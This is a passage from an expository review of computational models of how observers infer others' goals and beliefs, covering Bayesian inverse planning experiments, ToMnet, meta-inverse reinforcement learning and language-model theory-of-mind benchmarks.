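The product runs over the time steps, and the sum runs over every possible sequence of world states. The goal g has no time label because it stays the same for the whole path, while the belief b_t can change at each step. The food-truck model also holds desires constant within a scene.

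A POMDP planner will sometimes take extra steps to find something out, because the information can improve its later choices. If the building had a window near the student's office, the model would in some cases predict that he looks through it before walking round. The planner has no separate goal of finding out what is parked there, although people might well describe the trip to the corner that way. The model also assumes that the planner can think ahead without limit, whereas some later models use a planner that makes only partial plans.

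### Tea or coffee when beliefs are unknown

In the tea and coffee scene, the observer now has to consider all four possible minds. The table uses the same numbers as before. For example, a tea lover who thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the far room has tea values the walk there at 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4.

| Agent prefers | Agent's probability of tea | Value of walking to the coffee | Value of walking to the far room | Probability of walking to the coffee | Probability of walking to the far room |
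|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Tea | 0.1 | 2 | −4 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Coffee | 0.9 | 8 | −1.4 | 0.991 | 0.009 |
| Coffee | 0.1 | 8 | −4.6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

With an even prior, each mind starts at one quarter, and the quarters cancel. If the agent walks to the far room, the probability that it wants tea and expects to find it is

0.731 / (0.731 + 0.047 + 0.009 + 0.002) = 0.93

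One action has revealed both a desire and a belief, because only one of the four minds makes that walk at all likely. If the agent walks to the coffee instead, the probability that it prefers coffee is

(0.991 + 0.998) / (0.269 + 0.953 + 0.991 + 0.998) = 0.62

The observer in the previous section reached 0.84 by assuming that the agent knew about the tea. Most of the difference comes from the possibility that the agent loves tea but doubts there is any. This possibility now has a probability of 0.30, and the earlier observer never considered it.

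Evidence about what the agent believes also changes what the observer thinks it wants. If the host learns that the agent was fairly sure there was tea in the far room, the probability that it prefers coffee rises from 0.62 to 0.79. If the host learns that the agent doubted it, the probability falls to 0.51, because an agent with that belief would take the coffee whichever drink it preferred. If the agent looked into the far room on its way and saw the tea, the probability is 0.84 again. The earlier method is the special case in which the agent can see everything.

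The BToM observer is also slower to become confident in a mistake. After three days on which the agent takes the coffee without finding out about the tea, it assigns a probability of only 69% to the agent preferring coffee, while the earlier observer assigns 99%.

### The food-truck experiments

Baker and colleagues tested the full model against people's judgements in two experiments. In the first, 16 people watched animations of the student on a campus with two parking spaces and up to two of three possible trucks. They rated on seven-point scales how much he liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far space when he set out. The 78 scenes varied in the building layout, where he started, which trucks were there and which way he went. The analysis left out five scenes in which his path made no sense for a rational agent.

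The second experiment reversed the problem. The 176 participants knew that the agent liked the Afghani food cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian, but they didn't know where the carts were. The Afghani and Burmese carts might also be closed. In each of 19 scenes, participants used the agent's path alone to rate how likely each of the six possible cart arrangements was.

In one of these scenes, the agent looks into the north hall, then the west hall, then comes back and eats in the north hall. Nearly everyone judged that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. The agent left the north hall to look for something better, so the cart there wasn't the Afghani one. It gave up after looking west, so it must have found the Afghani cart there, closed. It was willing to come back to the north, so the cart there was Burmese. The model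 reached the same answer by computing a plan for each of the 24 possible worlds and checking which plans fitted the path.

Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. TrueBelief assumes the agent knows where everything is. NoCost assumes walking takes no effort. The motion-cue model leaves out mental states and predicts people's ratings from a weighted sum of features, such as whether the agent moved towards a truck. The correlations below come from scenes that the researchers did not use to fit each model.

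| Model | What the agent wants | What the agent believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The two simplified planners show that the parts of the model depend on each other. TrueBelief could not predict people's belief ratings, as expected, but it also did worse on desires because it could not explain a trip to a truck that wasn't there. NoCost failed on beliefs because it ignored the effort of walking. A walk round the building shows that the student expected something good there only if the student would rather not walk.

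The fit was weaker for beliefs than for desires, and for beliefs the motion-cue model did almost as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues point out that the cue model's predictions fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation within either. The cue model also needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second.

The 0.91 for desires is also less impressive than it looks. The scenes fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far space and coming back, and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for scene type, the model's predictions for individual scenes were almost unrelated to people's desire ratings. Its belief predictions were still modestly related to people's belief ratings, with a partial correlation of 0.28.

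Baker and colleagues also chose β to fit the participants' judgements. The best-fitting value was 2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second, and it had ranged from 0.5 to 5 for the most successful models in the maze experiments. Fitted this way, β measures how erratic people expect the agent to be. A program that judges real people would need to learn from their behaviour how erratic they actually are.

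Baker and colleagues suggest that people might also expect others to act rationally in situations where they don't. A model that matched human judgement perfectly would then make the same mistake.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning from one agent to two, so that an observer can infer whether one is trying to help or hinder the other, for instance in getting up a hill. People will also ask a friend for things they wouldn't ask a stranger for, so *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) includes costs that depend on the relationship, along with the usual value of the goal and physical effort. An observer can then infer two people's relationship from what they do.

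Some predictions require a model of one person that includes that person's model of someone else. Suppose a second guest sees the host watching the agent take the coffee, and wonders whether the host will now offer tea. That depends on what the host believes about the agent. If the host thinks that the agent had already seen the tea, the host will be 84% sure that the agent prefers coffee. If the host has no idea what the agent expected, the host will be only 62% sure, and more likely to offer tea.

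A Bayesian network, the usual way to draw a probabilistic model, has a fixed set of variables and links and cannot hold one inference inside another like this. General-purpose probabilistic programming languages can, but the nested models are easy to get wrong. In *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced memo, a language designed to make such models easier to write and faster to run.

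In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) give an example in the programming language memo. Ali chooses a bar after work, preferring good bars close to his office. Zoe wants to meet him but doesn't know where he will go. In memo, the word "chooses" marks a decision and names the person making it. The word "thinks" opens a block that contains one person's model of another, so Zoe's block contains her model of Ali and his choice. She then chooses a bar by its expected value, where meeting Ali is worth 10 and missing him is worth 0.

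Suppose there are two bars, and Zoe thinks Ali will pick the nearer one with probability 0.7. That bar is worth 7 to her and the other is worth 3, so with β at 1 she goes to the nearer one 98% of the time. If she is right about Ali, they meet on about 69% of evenings.

A programmer using an ordinary probabilistic language can easily write this model incorrectly, so that it predicts a meeting nearly every time. Such a language treats both choices as random quantities, and a carelessly written program gives extra weight to every combination in which they match, as though Zoe could control where Ali goes. The memo language tracks who makes each choice and who knows what. If Zoe's decision depends on something she can't know, memo reports an error and won't run the program.

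The word "observes" is used to model learning from events. If Zoe doesn't know where Ali works and happens to meet him at a bar, she can infer that his office is probably nearby and look for him in that area the next day. Blocks can also be nested to any depth to represent, for example, what Zoe thinks Ali thinks Zoe will do, although the calculations become heavy when agents model each other in full generality.

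Chandra and colleagues go further and propose that a theory of mind is something like a programming language. Each BToM model covers one situation, such as students and food trucks, while a language can describe any number of situations with the same few words. A programmer or, in a small prototype, a language model supplies facts about walls and distances from outside the language.

As an illustration, Chandra and colleagues remove "thinks" and "observes" from memo and keep "knows", which gives a person direct access to a fact. Programs in this smaller language can't represent false beliefs. If a sweet box really contains a pencil, such a program predicts that a newcomer will expect to find a pencil in it. Three-year-olds make the same prediction, but this match is weak evidence about children. Chandra and colleagues start by assuming that three-year-olds fail because they can't represent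 false beliefs, which Bloom and German would dispute. Chandra and colleagues describe the proposal as a sketch and leave open whether knowledge of things like personality and memory belongs in the language.

### Do people really invert a planner?

The alternative is that people learn which visible cues go with which mental states, for example that someone who reaches for a thing wants it. The experiments above give some support to both views. Cue-based models did nearly as well as the planning model in easy mazes and in judging what the student had believed, but much worse in predicting paths from new starting points and in locating hidden carts. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) also supports the planning account. It showed people a single action on a set of blocks and asked which of two final arrangements the agent was aiming for, or asked them to infer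 the action instead. Its planning model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.88, significantly better than those of a model based on simple heuristics.

But the cues in most of these comparisons were quite crude. Malik and Isik (2023) built a stronger cue-based model in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*. They used 500 animations of two shapes moving and pushing objects, and asked 308 people whether each pair was friendly, neutral or adversarial. Their neural network, SocialGNN, receives the position, speed and size of everything in each frame, along with which things are touching. It has no representation of goals or beliefs.

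SocialGNN predicted people's ratings better than an inverse planner on new animations similar to its training data. On 100 animations with new layouts and new goals, the inverse planner did better but needed thousands of times as much computing power. Each model also explained part of the pattern in people's ratings that the other did not. These results are consistent with people using cues for familiar scenes and something more like planning for unfamiliar ones.

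The comparison has two limits. SocialGNN learned from people's ratings of hundreds of animations, an advantage the planner didn't have. Judging whether two shapes are friendly is also a different task from judging what one of them believes, so the result doesn't show that cues would be enough to infer Sally's false belief about where her marble is.

The animations also give a rare chance to check people's judgements against the truth, because the program that made them assigned each shape its goals. In 296 of the animations, neither shape had a friendly or hostile goal. The most common human rating was still "friendly" for 80 of these and "adversarial" for 120, so an observer that matched people perfectly would have misjudged about two thirds of them.

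Brain scans haven't shown which of the two views is right either. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, scanned 25 adults while they watched some of the same animations. Each model explained some brain activity that the other didn't, both in a region involved in seeing social interactions and in one involved in thinking about mental states. The team had expected SocialGNN to match the first region and the inverse planner to match the second. SocialGNN's match rose and then fell over the ten seconds of each clip, while the planner's kept growing, which would make sense if people start with a quick visual impression and reason about goals afterwards. But the timing analysis was exploratory, and the difference in timing was clear in only one of the two regions.

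Baker and colleagues claim only that people's conclusions about beliefs and desires depend on each other in the way the equations describe. They leave open how the brain reaches those conclusions. A person might guess an agent's beliefs, use them to infer the agent's desires, and then revise the beliefs, without considering all the combinations at once. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a deep neural network could learn to make the routine inferences in a single fast pass, which would avoid much of the planning that makes BToM computationally demanding.

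## Learning a prior over agents: neural networks and meta-learning

A neural network can learn to interpret behaviour from examples, without a designer specifying how agents perceive and plan. It turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations that use adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs are close to the answers recorded in the examples.

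The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The network receives a situation and outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of whatever the agent did. This can work well for one agent with a long record, but it can't adapt to a new individual. Suppose half of a host's guests prefer tea, half prefer coffee, and all of them know there is tea in the far room. With the same numbers as before, coffee lovers walk to the coffee 99% of the time and tea lovers 18%. A network trained on all the guests will predict the average, 59%. It will still predict 59% for a guest who has gone to the far room every day this week, because its input doesn't include the guest's past actions and its weights are fixed after training.

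The solution is to include some of the guest's earlier choices in the input. After seeing one earlier choice, an ideal observer would predict coffee with 86% probability if the guest took coffee that time, and 19% if the guest went to the far room. A network can learn to approximate these probabilities through meta-learning, which here means training on many guests, with a few past choices from each as input and one more to predict.

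It is also an example of amortised inference. A Bayesian observer has to compare the possible minds again for every guest, whereas the network does most of its computation during training and then produces each answer in a single pass.

### How ToMnet works

The best-known network of this kind is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). It consists of three smaller networks:

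- The character net reads the agent's past episodes, turns each one into a vector and adds the vectors up. The sum is the character embedding.
- The mental-state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with the character embedding, and produces a mental-state embedding.
- The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state and predicts what the agent will do.

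In symbols, where τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the past episodes, τ_now is the current one so far and x is the current state:

e_char = Σ f(τⱼ)

e_mental = g(τ_now, e_char)

predicted policy = π̂(a | x, e_char, e_mental)

This division assumes that some things about an agent, such as its preferences and eyesight, stay the same from one episode to the next, while others depend on what has just happened. The design assumes little else about minds, not even that agents plan or choose well.

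Each training example contains some past episodes from one agent and a moment in a new episode. For the agent's next action a, the training error is

−log π̂(a | x, e_char, e_mental)

which is small when the network gave the real action a high probability. In most experiments, ToMnet also predicts which objects the agent will pick up and which squares it will visit, and these errors count equally. Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the total. Nobody specifies what the embeddings should contain, so they come to hold whatever helps with the predictions.

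Rabinowitz and colleagues compare ToMnet to Bayesian inference. The network's weights act as a prior because they capture what the training agents have in common, and the character embedding, which holds what the network has learned about one agent, serves as a posterior. ToMnet learns its prior from the agents it trains on, whereas in Bayesian theory of mind a designer writes it.

### A test with a known right answer

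The first experiment used agents simple enough for the researchers to calculate the ideal predictions. Each agent moved on an 11 × 11 grid by picking at random from five actions (up, down, left, right and stay), with its own fixed probability for each. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven they tend to be. At α = 0.01 almost every agent has one action it nearly always takes, while at α = 3 most agents use all five fairly often.

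If an agent has taken an action k times in n observations, the ideal prediction for that action is

(k + α) / (n + 5α)

| | Before any observation | After seeing the action once | After seeing it five times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| α = 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The same observation is almost conclusive about one kind of agent but provides little information about the other. ToMnet received neither the formula nor α. After it was trained on 1,000 agents of one kind, its predictions were close to the ideal ones for new agents of that kind but worse for agents of another kind.

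ToMnet also learned to handle a mixture of both kinds. In an even mixture, an agent that takes the same action twice has a 79% chance of being the predictable kind, compared with 5% for an agent that takes two different actions. An observer therefore has to infer the kind of agent as well as its habits, and ToMnet learned to do this without labels. Rabinowitz and colleagues say this result is unsurprising, since earlier work had shown that networks trained this way approximate Bayesian inference. But it does show that the network can be expected to learn a prior that suits its training population.

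### Inferring goals

The next agents had goals. Each grid held four objects and some randomly placed walls, and picking up an object ended the episode. Almost all of an agent's reward came from one favourite object. Each move reduced the reward by 0.01, and the agents planned perfectly.

Given one full episode of an agent's behaviour, ToMnet predicted the agent's next move, final object and likely path in a new maze, and these predictions broadly matched what the agent did. In a harder version, it received only one move from each of up to ten past episodes. Its predictions improved with more past moves, but even with none, it predicted that an agent would leave a corner or pick up the only object within reach. When the researchers limited the embedding to two numbers and plotted it, agents with the same favourite object lay close together. ToMnet had inferred the agents' preferences without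 outputting a reward function.

The researchers then raised the penalty for moving to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, which mostly went to the nearest object. If an agent had made a long trip to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go to the orange object from anywhere in a new maze. If it had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would do so again. The food-truck model draws the same kind of conclusion from a walk round a building, but only because its designers gave it a penalty for walking, whereas ToMnet learned from examples how effort and preference combine.

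### Three kinds of trained agent

In the third set of experiments, the agents were themselves neural networks that had learned by trial and error. They earned a reward for reaching a subgoal, marked with a star, and another for then picking up a favourite object. There were three kinds:

- Blind agents could not see the maze, but remembered their own moves and rewards.
- Sighted agents without memory saw the 5-by-5 area around them and reacted only to that.
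- Sighted agents with memory saw the same area and could remember what they had passed.

The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents, 40 of each kind, and tested it on 120 others. Each set was somewhat less varied than 120 separately trained agents would be, because it came from only 30 trained networks. The researchers made four agents from each network by relabelling the objects it saw, which gave each agent a different favourite.

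To find out what each part of ToMnet contributed, the researchers trained versions without the character net, the mental-state net or both. They also gave the full version embeddings that belonged to other agents. The table shows the errors in predicting new agents' next actions. The last column converts each error into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the real actions. A uniform guess would give 20%.

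| Version of ToMnet | Error | Typical probability of the real action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither embedding | 1.12 | 33% |
| Mental-state embedding only | 0.98 | 38% |
| Character embedding only | 0.86 | 42% |
| Both embeddings | 0.73 | 48% |
| Both, with another agent's mental-state embedding | 1.20 | 30% |
| Both, with another agent's character embedding | 1.69 | 18% |

The version with neither embedding is close to behaviour cloning, since its only input is the current state. Adding the correct character embedding improved predictions a lot, but a wrong one made them worse than guessing. The full version's errors were nearly the same for new agents (0.73) as for training agents (0.72), so it hadn't just memorised the training agents.

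ToMnet's predictions also fitted each kind of agent. It predicted that blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall, that sighted agents without memory would pick up whatever they came across, and that sighted agents with memory would explore and look for the star.

### Making the embedding readable

An embedding of two numbers was too small to predict these more complicated agents well. An embedding of eight numbers worked, but the researchers could see no structure in it. They solved this with an information bottleneck, a penalty that grows with the amount of information stored in the embedding.

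Under the bottleneck, the character net outputs a bell-shaped distribution q for each number instead of an exact value. The training error gains an extra term,

λ × KL(q ‖ p)

where p is a standard bell curve, the same for every agent, and KL measures how far q departs from it. A number that stays at p reveals nothing about the agent and costs nothing. The network therefore uses a number only if it improves the predictions by more than it costs. The researchers raised λ gradually from 0 to 0.01 during training.

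Four of the eight numbers reverted to p. Of the other four, two separated the three kinds of agent and two separated agents by their favourite object. For blind agents, the two numbers for favourite object also stayed at p, since these agents' behaviour does not show what they prefer.

The embedding also revealed a difference between agents that the researchers had not known about. Sighted agents without memory fell into two clusters, and the researchers compared the predictions for each and found that one cluster explored mazes clockwise and the other anticlockwise. But the bottleneck only separated the differences between agents, so the researchers had to work out what each number meant. For most of the numbers, they used labels they already had, such as each agent's favourite object.

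### The swap test

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the Sally-Anne test to find out whether ToMnet would predict the actions of agents with false beliefs. When an agent reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the other four objects would instantly trade places. An agent that could see the swap could change its plans, while an agent too far away to see it would head for where its favourite object used to be. ToMnet's input always showed the whole grid, including swaps the agent couldn't see.

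ToMnet was trained on 40 sighted agents with memory and tested on 40 others. In the staged version, an agent saw its favourite blue object and then walked away to the star. If the objects were swapped within two squares of the agent, where it could see the change, it became much less likely to turn back. Swaps further away didn't affect its next move. ToMnet predicted both patterns.

ToMnet's predictions were less sharp for the swaps that occurred naturally in random mazes. The agents could see nothing outside their field of view, but ToMnet gave some weight to changes just beyond it. When the population included agents with different fields of view, ToMnet estimated from past episodes how far each one could see, and predicted that short-sighted agents would miss more swaps.

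Surprisingly, a ToMnet trained only on episodes without swaps made predictions that followed the same pattern, even though it had never observed an agent acting on a false belief of this kind. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an observer can learn that agents act on their own beliefs about the world just by watching competent agents that see only part of it. They do not credit the result to any special feature of the ToMnet's design.

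### Learning to report beliefs

Up to this point, ToMnet predicted only behaviour. It could predict that an agent would turn left but had no output for where the agent thought the blue object was. The researchers therefore added a belief head, an extra output that gives, for every object, a probability for each of the 121 squares and for the object being missing.

To give the belief head examples to learn from, the researchers also trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict these reports. At test time, ToMnet received only the agents' behaviour as input. It correctly predicted that agents with a smaller field of view would report more false beliefs.

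This supervision is strong, and Rabinowitz and colleagues admit that the method probably won't scale in this form, because an observer in the real world can't look up other people's beliefs. They suggest that people might learn from their limited access to their own minds. The agents' reports also had no effect on their actions, although an agent's memory produced both. The belief head therefore learned to predict the agent's reports, which might differ from whatever guided its movements.

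Later systems have used similar supervision. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognise intentions in a cooking game, such as picking up an onion, using correct labels supplied by the game.

Learning to predict beliefs may also slightly improve a network's predictions of behaviour. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) compared two networks that predicted behaviour, one of which also predicted beliefs. The largest reliable difference came after training on 25 maps, when the one predicting beliefs was 69.5% accurate and the other 67.6%.

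### Learning a prior over rewards

ToMnet's embeddings are useful for prediction, but a program can't plan with them as it can with a reward function. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning (meta-IRL) learns from many tasks which reward functions are likely, then uses this prior to infer the rewards in a new task from a few demonstrations.

One method comes from Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network with weights θ computes the reward from an image. For a new task, the method starts from θ and adjusts the weights to fit the demonstrations:

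φ = θ − η ∇L_train(θ)

L is the maximum-entropy IRL error, which is large when the demonstrations are improbable under the current rewards, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Meta-training is used to find a starting point θ from which this adjustment works well. For each training task, the weights are adjusted on some demonstrations and the error L_test(φ) is measured on others from the same task. θ is then changed to reduce the total error across tasks. The starting point acts as a prior because a few small adjustments can't take the weights far from it. In simple cases this is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on θ, but for deep networks only roughly so.

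Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses with first-person images. An agent had to walk to an object or place, or pick up an object and take it somewhere else. The table shows how often the agent succeeded at a new task after the method was given five demonstrations of it.

| Method | Carrying, familiar houses | Walking, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Walking, new houses |
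|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| IRL after ordinary training on all tasks | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| Meta-IRL before adjusting to the task | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |
| Meta-IRL after adjusting | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

Behaviour cloning failed almost completely with so few demonstrations. Ordinary training on all the earlier tasks did slightly worse than learning from scratch, because a reward function that suits the average task is a poor starting point for any particular one. The meta-trained starting point was also a bad reward function by itself, but it was easy to adjust. Its advantage depends on how scarce demonstrations are. In a simpler navigation task, learning from scratch did as well once there were about 20 demonstrations. The method also needs a model of how actions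 change the world and must solve a planning problem for every adjustment.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) avoids both requirements with a design closer to ToMnet. One network maps a single demonstration to an embedding m, and another computes the reward f(s, a, m). The two are trained together by adversarial IRL on demonstrations from a mix of tasks, without task labels. Because the reward network could otherwise ignore m and learn an average reward for all the tasks, the training also favours rewards that produce behaviour from which m can be inferred.

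In the original environments, policies that imitated the demonstrations did about as well as this method, but they did worse when the researchers changed the environment. In one test, the program was given a demonstration of a point moving around a barrier to a new target, and then the researchers moved the barrier to the other side. The imitation policy kept sending the point the old way and scored about −29, while an agent trained on the inferred rewards scored −9, close to the expert's −5. In another test, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged creature. The imitation policy scored −28, the agent trained on the inferred rewards scored 153, and the expert scored 331.

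The comparison is slightly uneven because the agent with the inferred rewards could practise in the changed environment and the imitators couldn't. But agents that practised with rewards from two other methods, including adversarial IRL without an embedding, also failed. A single demonstration was therefore enough to identify the goal if that goal resembled those in training.

### Later networks

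ToMnet compresses an agent's entire history into one vector, which can lose details that matter later. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) adds a memory to retain such details and tests it on false-belief tasks that include distractions and require remembering events from long before. Mao and colleagues describe two other variants. ToMnet+ infers the social network among agents from how they interact, and Trait-ToM represents an agent's character as a set of fast-changing weights instead of a vector.

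In the original experiments, the observer saw everything and took no part in the action. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) puts the observer inside a team in a simulated kitchen, where it sees only part of the scene and its actions affect what its teammates do. The network predicts each teammate's next action and whether the teammate likes or dislikes aspects of the task. Its embeddings then guide a second network that plans for the whole team. Recent observations of the teammates mattered most when the observer had no earlier record of them.

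In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) claim the largest improvement. They simulated 100 pedestrians on a map of a real campus with 3,185 locations, each making 1,000 trips by the shortest path. The network predicts a trip's destination from its first part, using three successive embeddings called belief, desire and intention. The table gives Brier scores, which range from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong one.

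| Method | After 25% of the trip | After 95% of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| HiVAE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ToMnet | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.96 | 0.42 |

There are reasons to doubt these scores. HiVAE's score barely changes between a quarter of the way through the trip and nearly the end, although an observer that infers a destination from a path should become more certain as the walker approaches. The same 100 pedestrians appear in training and testing, so the test doesn't measure how well the network adapts to a new person, which is what ToMnet was designed to do. The Bayesian baseline's score after 95% of the trip also got worse by 0.84 when the pedestrians' preferences changed, although Doering and colleagues expected no effect because the baseline uses only the current path.

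The names of the three embeddings are also misleading. Removing levels made the predictions worse, but Doering and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training ties the "belief" level to what a pedestrian believes.

### The shortcut objection

A network could pass the swap test without representing beliefs. In *Mind the gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that this is a general problem. Training favours accurate predictions or high scores, so if a simple rule about positions and distances is enough to achieve them, training doesn't push the network to learn anything about minds. Researchers also can't rule this out by choosing a better task, because no known task requires theory of mind.

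Their clearest example is an experiment in which an agent learned to take food only when a dominant agent couldn't see it. The agent may have worked out what the dominant agent saw, but it could have done equally well with a rule that combined the dominant agent's position, the direction it faced and the location of the food.

ToMnet could have learned a rule for the swap test much like Grace's rule that Harold goes to the last place he saw the food truck. For example, it could have learned that an agent goes to where its favourite object was when the agent last passed close by. Aru and colleagues claim only that the published tests don't exclude such rules, not that they have found them in ToMnet or the other systems they discuss.

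Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin make a stronger claim in a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They built a variant of ToMnet without the mental-state net and trained it on more varied maps, with about a tenth of the training devoted to false-belief scenes. It predicted paths accurately, but they attribute this mostly to recognising patterns from those scenes. They give no measurements that separate pattern recognition from inference. Their explanation also doesn't fit the original ToMnet very well, which made similar predictions without any swaps in its training.

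That result and ToMnet's adjustment to different fields of view together form the best reply to the objection. A fixed rule about distance would treat all agents alike. ToMnet's rule has to include what each agent prefers, how far it can see and where things were when it last saw them, and combine these correctly in situations missing from the training data. A defender could say that information which does all this already functions as a belief, whatever its form inside the network. A critic could answer that it does so only on small grids with one kind of surprise, and that a belief should also help explain other kinds of behaviour.

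Some evidence from another kind of network suggests that training on one type of belief problem can carry over to others. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained a small language model only on Sally-Anne stories with questions about what one character believes, then tested it on questions about what one character thinks another believes. With three possible answers, the model was right 56% to 79% of the time, depending on the complexity of the story, compared with 33% for random guessing. But random guessing is a weak comparison, because a model that answered only what the second character believes would also be right whenever the first character was not mistaken about that belief.

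Aru and colleagues propose looking inside the networks. Researchers could train a simple program to read an agent's beliefs from the network's internal activity, then disable the part that seems to carry them. If the network still predicted false-belief behaviour correctly, it would probably be relying on something else. The test with other agents' embeddings showed that ToMnet's predictions depend on its embeddings, but not whether the embeddings contain beliefs. Aru and colleagues add that people also fall back on quick rules when they are busy with something else, so using a shortcut wouldn't make a network unlike them.

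## Language models as proposers and learners of mental-state hypotheses

ToMnet could learn about agents only from the simulated ones in its training set. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, has more evidence to learn from because people often write about what others want, believe and do.

Researchers use language models to interpret behaviour in three ways. They can describe a scene to the model and ask it for an answer. They can have the model suggest possible mental states and estimate how likely each one makes the observed actions, then combine these estimates using Bayes' rule. Or they can train the model to give the result of that calculation in a single pass.

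### Asking for an answer

Most early tests were stories like the Sally-Anne test. In 2023, Michal Kosinski took language models' success on false-belief stories as evidence that theory of mind may have emerged in them without anyone designing it. Tomer Ullman replied that the models failed after trivial changes to the stories, such as making the container transparent so that the character could see inside. A year later, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief stories but was worse at recognising a faux pas. Those models are now several generations old. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 200 questions about stories from the Hi-ToM benchmark, some of which involve four levels of beliefs about beliefs. GPT-5.4 got 87% right, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, released in 2024.

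A story usually says who was in the room and what happened, but an observer who only watches has to work out what the person saw as well as what they want. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 134 videos of simulated people looking for things in apartments, along with text describing the rooms and the actions. Each of the 600 questions has two possible answers. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table, opens and closes a cabinet, and heads towards another. There is a cupcake in the microwave, where she hasn't looked yet. She probably wants the cupcake, because she could have picked up the glass.

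The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the seven question types and for all seven combined. BIP-ALM is Jin and colleagues' own method.

| | Belief, when it is true | Belief, when it is false | Goal, after the person closes a container and takes nothing | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4V | 94.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 44.0 |
| BIP-ALM with Llama 2 | 88.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 76.7 |

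GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did about as well as humans when the person's belief was true. When the belief was false, GPT-4V did far worse than guessing, apparently because its answers reflected what was really there instead of what the person believed. It did even worse when someone closed a container without taking anything. Jin and colleagues suspect that it treated one of the things inside as what the person wanted.

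Newer models have solved only part of this problem. In Liao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 answered 98% of the belief questions correctly, about as many as people do, but only 50% of the goal questions, which is no better than guessing.

### Language models inside a Bayesian observer

BIP-ALM stands for Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models. Running a planner for every candidate mind is slow in an apartment full of objects and cupboards, so BIP-ALM gets the probability of each action from a language model instead. It works in four steps:

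1. GPT-4 turns the text into symbols, such as In(apple, fridge), and a vision program does the same for the video. BIP-ALM merges them into one record of states and actions.
2. GPT-4 turns the two possible answers into two hypotheses, each with a goal g and a belief b about where the object is.
3. BIP-ALM works out what the person could see at each earlier step, and from that estimates what they believed at the time, b̂. It assumes that at the start they thought every location equally likely.
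4. A smaller language model reads the state, the goal and the belief, and gives the probability of the action the person actually took.

The score of each hypothesis is

π(a_t | g, b) × P(b | b̂_{t−1}, s_t) × Π π(a_τ | g, b̂_τ)

The first factor is the probability of the latest action, a_t, given the goal and belief. The second is how plausible the belief is given what the person had seen, and the product covers the earlier actions. The method selects the hypothesis with the higher score. Suppose someone who wanted a wine glass would walk past one 5% of the time, while someone who wanted a cupcake would do so 50% of the time. Seeing the person walk past the glass then multiplies the odds in favour of the cupcake by ten.

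The comparison with GPT-4V is slightly unfair because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned BIP-ALM's small language model on 1,000 videos from the same simulator, with the correct goals and beliefs supplied. But this training doesn't explain the whole difference. A video model that they fine-tuned on the same training set did no better than guessing, and BIP-ALM did better than GPT-4 even without fine-tuning.

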